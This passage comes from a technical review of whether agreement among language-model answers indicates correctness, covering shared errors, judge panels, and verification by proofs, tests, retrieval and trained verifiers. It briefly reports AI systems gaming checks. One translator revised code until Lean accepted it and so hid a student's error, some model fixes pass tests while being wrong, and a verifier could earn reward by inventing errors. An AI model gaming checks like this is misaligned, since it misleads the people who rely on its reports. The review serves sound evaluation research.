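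They then compared consistency with 215 mistakes that physicians had confirmed in AI medical advice. In one case, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness and asked whether the problem was really anxiety. The model's answer described the symptoms as fitting anxiety and listed signs that would need urgent care, but the physicians considered its urgent safety advice inadequate. The dataset records which models repeat each mistake. The comparison left out Gemini 3 Pro because its provider had withdrawn it, leaving nine models and 440 combinations of model and medical concept.

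More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient for consistency was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. So if one model repeats 40% of the mistakes, a model with the same exam accuracy and a consistency score 0.2 higher would repeat about 45%. The p-value was 0.036 after allowing for similarities between results from the same model or concept.

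This result is fragile. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66), so the finding depends on differences between nine models. Leaving out the test of incomplete reasoning reduced the coefficient to 0.617, which is no longer statistically significant.

The design also has the weakness that Li and colleagues tried to avoid. In all ten yes-or-no tests, the consistent answer is "yes", even when the question is whether an example is invalid. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score, and correcting for chance doesn't prevent this. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to agree. That tendency might explain the result, because a model that readily agrees may also accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is anxiety. The study is a good reason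 not to choose a medical model by its consistency score, but it's weak evidence that consistency itself leads to mistakes.

### Building checks for a new task

Most factual tasks have some answers that constrain others. If a model says that the museum moved 200 works, its separate answers about paintings, sculptures and everything else should add up to 200. If it says that the wing closed in March and hasn't reopened, it should also say that visitors couldn't enter in April. A tester can build checks from such facts as follows:

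1. Write down relations that hold for every correct set of answers. Exact ones, such as sums and negations, are better than rules with exceptions.
2. Generate the related questions, from fixed templates where possible. If a language model writes them, have a second call verify the relation, as Paleka and colleagues did.
3. Ask each question in a separate conversation. Otherwise the model can adjust one answer to fit another.
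4. Repeat some questions in different wordings to separate lasting conflicts from chance variation.
5. Score some trivial strategies, such as always answering "yes" or "50%". If one passes, add checks that it fails.
6. Read a sample of the violations before reporting a failure rate.

The measured inconsistency also depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) put the same questions and their negations to a Qwen model. The average violation was 0.122 when the model stated its probability in words and 0.293 when the researchers read it from the probabilities of the first token.

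For probabilities, one calculation can replace a long list of checks. Andrews lists every possible state of the world and uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

L = max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i (e_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the forecast for event i, b_i is the stake on it, and e_ij is 1 if the event happens in state j and 0 otherwise. L is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. For the forecasts 0.6 and 0.5, betting half a unit against each guarantees a profit of 0.05. This matches the minimum error found at the start of this section because, by the duality theorem of linear programming, at least one forecast must always be off by L or more. The number of states can double with each added event, so ten unrelated events need 1,024 states.

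### Faulty questions and coherent mistakes

A mistake in writing the related questions can look like an inconsistency in the model. "Will the wing reopen before June?" and "Will the wing reopen after June?" seem to be opposites, but the wing could also reopen during June or never. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.3 are therefore perfectly coherent. (Forecasts that add up to more than 1 would still prove an error, since both events can't happen.)

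Such mistakes are easy to miss. In one sample question from Paleka and colleagues, the title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the detailed rules accept a landing up to the end of 2030. If the first landing happened during 2030, the original question and a negation based on the title alone would both resolve to yes.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how common false alarms are. In software engineering, metamorphic testing means checking relations between outputs when the correct outputs are unknown. The researchers ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer", and 18% failed. They examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. If that share held for all the failures, the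 true fault rate would be about 11%. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that tests of some individual relations failed up to 80% of the time. A rate that high is a reason to check whether the relation is valid before attributing the failures to the model.

Coherent answers can also be wrong. If the correct probability of reopening is 0.1, a model that assigns 0.9 to reopening and 0.1 to not reopening passes the negation check despite being badly wrong. If the wing closed in May but a model dates the closure to March, its answers to related questions can all fit a March closure. More such questions will expose the mistake only if the model answers one of them with a correct fact that conflicts with a March closure.

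## What agreement shows about correctness

A model that dates the museum's closure to March in every sample may know the date, or it may have learned a wrong one. How far the agreement should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often the samples also agree when the model is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement | right) / P(agreement | wrong).

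Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its samples all agree on 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. An answer then has an 88% chance of being right if the samples agree and a 25% chance if they don't. But if the samples also agree on 80% of the questions it gets wrong, the chances are 72% and 54%, so agreement barely raises the chance above the original 70%. The same calculation applies to agreement between two models.

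### Mistakes that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it every time. They took a model's greedy answer to each question, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 answers entailed one another. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a science dataset, and the models answered in their own words.

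Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve. Valentin and colleagues saw something similar in code, where comparing samples exposed fewer of the stronger models' faults.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting the two kinds of error in answers by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

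| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is at or near its minimum, so right answers can't score much lower. How much this matters in practice depends on how often samples agree on a wrong answer.

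In the last row, the second model reads the first model's answer, and a classifier uses the hidden states of both. Tan and colleagues tried this because they had noticed that models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. The method needs graded answers to train on and access to both models' internals.

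### How often agreed answers are wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The students wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question.

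For each set of 50 samples, Ding compared the share that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompting method and benchmark, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the models, was also the most consistent on GPQA. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only about 4 points below the model's 52% error rate over all cases. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was wrong in 36% of high-agreement cases and 48% of all cases on the same questions.

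Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same for only 35% of them. Free-form answers don't have this problem. Some of the questions also appear to have wrong answer keys, so a model that always answers one of them correctly seems to be making a self-consistent error.

In a small check of Anthropic's models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time at the same level of agreement. An error rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another model's, even when both come from the same company.

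*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why wrong answers agree. If a model has an 80% chance of answering March each time, most samples will say March even if they are independent. The researchers estimated such preferences from some runs of a question and used them to predict the agreement in other runs. In Ding's data, the preferences accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In five open-weight models that the researchers sampled themselves, the preferences accounted for nearly all of it. Drawing more samples measures a model's preference more precisely, but it can't show whether the preferred answer is right.

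### Reasoning models and open answers

Ding didn't test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. The measure was the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

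C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If the museum's wing closed in May, four of the five sample answers are wrong and three of those say March, so C = (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5.

On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised C from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. C also rose on the other four benchmarks. But the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree.

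In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both have since been replaced, but they are newer than Ding's main models. The researchers drew 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three are multiple-choice, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for figures calculated from company accounts. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each change. They scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1.

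| Agreement | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Low agreement was much stronger evidence of a mistake than high agreement was of a correct answer. The error rate was 8.7% overall, 5.8% when agreement was high and 33.7% when it was low. By Bayes' rule, high agreement was only 1.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, while low agreement was 5.3 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

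Overall, 60% of the wrong answers had high agreement. The share was lowest on the easiest exam, at 48%, and highest on FinQA, at 83%, so removing the answer options didn't solve the problem. The counts overstate the evidence because each question appears many times with different changes, so one persistent mistake can account for many of the 2,014 errors.

The proportion of errors that repeat varies widely between studies. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) classed only 13.4% of errors as stable, but it used a stricter definition and a different kind of model, which refines a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Translation doesn't reliably expose repeated errors. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about business partnerships, three recent Qwen models gave the same wrong structured answer in both languages for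 21.5% to 26.2% of question pairs.

### Independently written programs

A second author may catch mistakes that the first keeps repeating, but only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming assumed that programmers working separately would do so. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each independently wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

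The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. If program i fails with probability p_i and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same test is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Here P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that no program fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. With the failure rates from the experiment, this predicts about 126 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

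About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

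Knight and Leveson's experiment counted cases where two or more programs failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed, so comparing the outputs could have exposed some of these failures. It also covered only one task, with programs of about 1,000 lines or fewer. Knight and Leveson concluded that writing several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

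### Mistakes that different models share

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

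Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This may be because accurate models fail mainly on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because any mistake a model shared with the grader counted as correct.

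Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was better than the average model (74.6%) but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of them.

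These figures are much higher than the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, partly because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right and required it to repeat the mistake every time. The 60% and 87% figures cover only models that were wrong. Open questions also have more possible wrong answers. In Althoubi's tests of single models, two wrong answers matched 59% to 77% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 10% to 59% of the time on open-ended mathematics. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably overstate how often two models' free-form mistakes match. Judge models that answer yes or no are an exception, since two wrong judges must give the same verdict.

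### How many votes a panel is worth

A common way to make a judge more reliable is to take a majority vote among several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated how many independent judges such a panel is equivalent to. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct.

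Give each judge a 1 for a wrong verdict and a 0 for a right one. Suppose that these scores all have variance σ² and that any two judges' scores have correlation φ. The average score of k judges then has variance

σ² (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k,

while the average score of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This m is the effective number of votes. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise m above 1/0.391 = 2.56.

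The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes and did worse than its best member.

The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall, so unanimity was informative. But they were all wrong on the other 9.1%, and independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. Some of the mistakes may be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the pairs.

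The same formula applies to free numerical answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers to each question had been as likely to be too high as too low. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and 30 answers were worth 1.65 independent ones. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the largest models.

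### Agreement after discussion

Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if the models have seen each other's answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams discuss their estimates for three rounds, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, but the error the team members shared hardly changed.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined panels of medical AI agents that discuss a question until they agree. When the agents agreed immediately, 13.4% of their answers were wrong, compared with 58.2% when they took until the fourth round. Agreement at the end was almost useless for detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51 for a small Qwen model, because the panels stop once they agree. Agreement in the first round was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. Anyone using agreement as evidence should therefore record each model's answer before the discussion starts.

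### The rate of false agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models each accept or reject the same claims. False agreement occurs when both accept a claim that is false. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

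The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the addition due to correlation.

Suppose that one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is 0.5%. If the first model makes every mistake that the second makes, the share is 5%, ten times as high. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share is 0.005 + 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.218 = 0.029, or 2.9%, where 0.3 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two models' errors. The two error rates are therefore not enough to calculate how often both models accept the same false claim.

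A tester needs correct labels to measure these error rates and their correlation. Without labels, it is still possible to prove that some shared errors exist, by extending the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues to two models:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For the museum, the pair might be "The east wing closed in March" and "The east wing did not close in March".
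2. Ask both models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims. In each of these pairs, both models must have accepted the false claim, whichever one it is.
4. Divide by the number of pairs. The result is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is then 10%, and the bound is 6%.

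In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Suppose the wing closed in May, and two models both accept the March claim and reject its opposite. Two correct models would give the same verdicts if the wing had closed in March, so no calculation based on the verdicts alone can raise the bound. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently may therefore have a bound close to zero and still make many mistakes.

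Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The bound at first seemed to reveal most of the shared errors, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. Once the researchers corrected for that tendency, it revealed 30% to 78% of them, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, covering inference, reading questions and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the bound could prove only that 2% to 11% were.

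### Pairing models from different families

Choosing models from different families made their errors less similar but barely changed the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with two kinds of classifier applied to a model's hidden states. With one, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

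The formula helps explain this. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. But if the less similar model also accepts 8% of false claims instead of 5%, false agreement returns to 2.9%. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than average. Without these models, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one point with one classifier and not at all with the other.

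Individual pairs differed much more, with rates from 0.5% to 29%. It is therefore better to choose a second model for its accuracy, and for how rarely it repeats the first model's mistakes on a labelled sample, than for its maker. In Chejarla's tests, the second model answered the question itself, and using one from another family was clearly more helpful than sampling the same model again. Two models can give different wrong answers to an open question, and their disagreement then exposes the error.

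### When agreement is useful

Agreement is most useful for ranking answers on ordinary factual questions, where many mistakes are guesses that vary between samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with classifiers trained on hidden states, across 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The two methods did about equally well on standard questions, but semantic entropy did far worse on questions about common misconceptions, which a model may have learned from many sources.

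Agreement between judges can also be a good sign of correctness when the judges have a reference answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of conversations about images, 11 judge models decided whether a model's final answer meant the same as the reference. On 400 conversations that people checked, the majority verdict was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The majority was right 94.8% of the time when the judges split, and 99.1% when they were unanimous. These results are much better than Kohli's, probably because a reference answer leaves less room for shared misconceptions. However, the 99.1% figure comes from only about 111 conversations, apparently with one mistake.

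Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer, even when agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the financial tests, the answers with low agreement made up about 10% of the total but contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing only those answers would have found about four times as many errors as reviewing the same number at random, but it would have missed the other 60%.

A tester should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. If a sample of 100 contains no mistakes, the true error rate in that group is probably below 3%. This check is especially important for essays and reports, because most of the studies above used multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts or short answers, and often tested models that have since been replaced.

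If people will rely on the explanation as well as the answer, testers should compare both. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of six models making clinical decisions, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their explanations shared on average only 9% of the medical concepts cited in either one. Some of these differences may be harmless, since one decision can have several good reasons, but matching answers don't show that the models used the same evidence.

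## Verifying an output with evidence from outside the model

Comparing answers can't expose a mistake they all share, but checking them against outside evidence can. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 do banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. When all ten runs gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the runs disagreed, at least one was right on 74% of the disputed points, but the most common answer was right on only 47%.

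In one example, a model is asked for a company's revenue in three separate runs. Two runs copy 100 million from a draft report, the third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the figure in dollars. The files' version history shows that the third run has the right amount. The source's metadata shows that the currency is euros, so all three runs have the wrong currency.

The same model did the tasks and checked the results. Checking and revising the work raised Claude's average score on five benchmarks by 6.4 points over a single run. Giving the model the files without the checking procedure produced only about half of the improvement that came from choosing a better run.

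The table lists the main kinds of verifier, roughly in order of how much a pass can establish.

| Verifier | What it checks | What it assumes | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or exhaustive test | Every step of a proof, or every possible input | The formal statement or expected results match what the user meant | The statement is true, or the program is right on every input |
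| Partial tests | Selected inputs | The other inputs would give no surprises | The program is right on the selected inputs |
| Document retrieval | Whether sources support a claim | The sources are right and the search found the relevant ones | At least one source supports the claim |
| Trained verifier | Signs of error learned from graded examples | New outputs resemble the examples | The verifier found no serious error |
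| Judge model with a rubric | A list of requirements | The list covers what matters | The judge thinks the output meets the requirements |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer examines | The reviewer has enough knowledge and time | The reviewer found no serious error |

### Proof checkers and exhaustive tests

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, no matter who wrote the proof. As *FaithformBench* (2026) explains, the kernel can also establish that a statement is false by accepting a proof of its negation. If nobody finds a proof of the statement or its negation, the question stays open.

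If a program has few possible inputs, testing all of them gives similar certainty. The museum's ticket function needs only 121 runs to cover every age from 0 to 120. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Testing them all would take 585 years at a billion tests per second, so certainty requires a proof.

### When a proof proves the wrong theorem

The kernel checks the formal statement, but not whether it means what its author intended. Suppose someone translates "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into Lean but types "less than" instead of "greater than". There are no primes below 2, so the new statement is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even though that proof has no bearing on the original claim.

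Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, built a test set of 2,183 pairs of ordinary-language and formal statements, some deliberately mistranslated, for example by swapping quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") or leaving out assumptions. Checking that the formal statement was valid Lean code caught 41% of the mistranslations, and a judge model caught 63%. Their method generates statements that should follow from the original or imply it, then tests whether the formal version has the same relations to them. It caught 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. However, a model also translates these test statements, so it may repeat the original misreading.

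Translation is less reliable when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). For example, when a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the dimensions didn't match and Lean rejected the code. The system then revised the code until Lean accepted it, which silently corrected the student's mistake.

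If a problem has only one right answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal translation of the problem must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this check to 626 problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and flagged 1.8% of them. The true share of bad translations may be higher, since a wrong translation can still have only one provable answer.

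Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the formal statement and any new definitions it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof, which the reader can leave for the kernel to check.

### Partial tests

Most software is too complex to test exhaustively, so passing the tests shows only that the code works on the inputs someone thought to try. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and their fixes must pass the projects' own tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The tests check the output of `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, which depends on it. A fix that repairs `escape()` but breaks `urlize()` would pass.

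To measure how common such failures are, *SWE-Proof* (2026) had an automated auditor write new tests for fixes that had passed all the existing ones. A new test counted only if the developers' fix passed it and the model's fix failed it. The auditor overturned 26.8% of the fixes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies with lower figures. One found that 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong, and the other found that 12.75% of all fixes were wrong but passed. The newer figure may be higher partly because the auditor was searching for failures. Some of the overturned fixes may also be acceptable alternatives that behave differently from the developers' version.

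This gap nearly closed when the specifications were written in a formal language, where requiring a machine-checked proof lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 points.

Testers without a formal specification can still find out how much their tests miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates incorrect fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. It also looks for code that the fix affects but no test runs. Both steps are worth taking before treating a pass as evidence of correctness.

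### Checking a claim against documents

Many factual claims have no formal statement or test, but a program can look for documents that support or contradict them. FActScore, a 2023 system, split biographies into single facts and checked each one. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), its fact extraction didn't work outside biographies. SAFE extended the approach to other subjects in 2024, using web searches. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with human crowd workers on 72% of facts and was judged right in 76 of 100 cases where they disagreed.

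A third system from 2024, VeriScore, also penalizes answers that say too little. If S of an answer's A claims have support and a good answer should contain K supported claims, then, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out,

precision = S/A, recall = min(S/K, 1),

and the score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, where K is 20, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and a score of 0.53.

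These systems mostly read the short extracts that a search engine returns. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker that reads whole documents. Applied to the claim "The east wing closed in March", it would work like this:

1. It reads the full report that contains the claim to find out which museum and year the sentence refers to.
2. It writes several search queries, for example for the museum's announcements and for local news about the flood.
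3. It retrieves the documents and summarizes them. Suppose the first is a notice from February saying that the wing will close in March.
4. It asks detailed questions about each document, such as "On what date did visitors lose access?" A newspaper article from June says that the museum postponed the closure until May.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it returns to step 2. Otherwise it labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive and gives its reasons.

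Here the claim is contradicted, but a checker that stopped at the February notice would have passed it.

Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. The first four rows use GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| DeepFact, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
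| DeepFact, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not reported |

On this material, the two older systems scored below the roughly 59% they would have got by calling every sentence supported. They seldom found support for complex claims and rejected many true ones. However, the comparison may favour DeepFact, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reading verdicts from versions of the same checker. DeepFact also did well on SciFact, an independent set of scientific claims, matching 84.6% of the labels.

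Checking a report of 100 sentences this way would cost $116, or $21 if the sentences were checked in groups of ten. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by checking simple sentences whole, splitting up only the complex ones, and searching again only for the parts that the first search left unresolved.

If a report cites its sources, the checker only has to decide whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. On 208 scientific claims, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found no clear difference between GPT-4o (AUROC 0.87), a 3-billion-parameter model (0.88) and a small entailment model (0.90), so a small local model may be enough. None of these checks helps if the source is wrong, or if several websites have copied the same mistake.

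### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier learns from graded examples to judge new solutions. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on school mathematics problems (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose the one it rated most likely to be correct. The training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. OpenAI later had people label individual steps, producing the PRM800K dataset.

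Recent verifiers judge whole proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues had experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). During training, a verifier that gave a score of s′ to a proof with an expert score of s earned a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier could still earn the reward by giving the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check the reported errors and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

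Labels can also come from a proof checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a verifier on 10,264 ordinary-language proofs matched to Lean proofs. That verifier did better on four of five reported measures than one trained the same way on PRM800K's 70,502 examples.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier for university-level proofs and measured its error rates. It judges a proof as follows:

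1. The verifier reads the problem and the proof and looks for errors in each step.
2. It decides whether each error is fatal or recoverable. A slip in notation is recoverable, but a false claim that the conclusion depends on is fatal.
3. It gives a verdict on the whole proof, with reasons.
4. It repeats the process seven more times without access to its earlier verdicts. The system accepts the proof only if all eight verdicts are favourable.

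On 94 proofs kept out of the training data, the system accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. A single pass accepted 81.4% and rejected 77.0%. If the eight passes had made independent mistakes, all eight would have accepted fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs and only 19% of valid ones. The passes evidently repeat most of their mistakes, as repeated samples of an answer often do.

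General models are less balanced verifiers. On Kong and colleagues' full set of 888 proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%, and nearly all of its wrong rejections came from being too strict about minor points. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), about 32% to 77% of the proofs that one Qwen model accepted were valid, depending on the grading prompt. A verifier's measured error rates therefore apply only to the prompt and kind of problem tested.

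### Rubrics for tasks with many good answers

There is no single right way to write a letter telling visitors that the east wing has closed, but a tester can write a rubric, which is a list of requirements such as "gives the closing date", "explains how to get a refund" and "doesn't promise a reopening date". A judge model then checks each requirement separately, and two very different letters can both satisfy the rubric.

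Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 LLM judges on 2,458 requirements for research reports and coding sessions. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on requirements that the output met and on those that it didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Of the 18, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the reports, with 94.7%, but scored 86.5% on the coding sessions. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding sessions, with 89.4%, and scored 91.4% on the reports. People scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding sessions.

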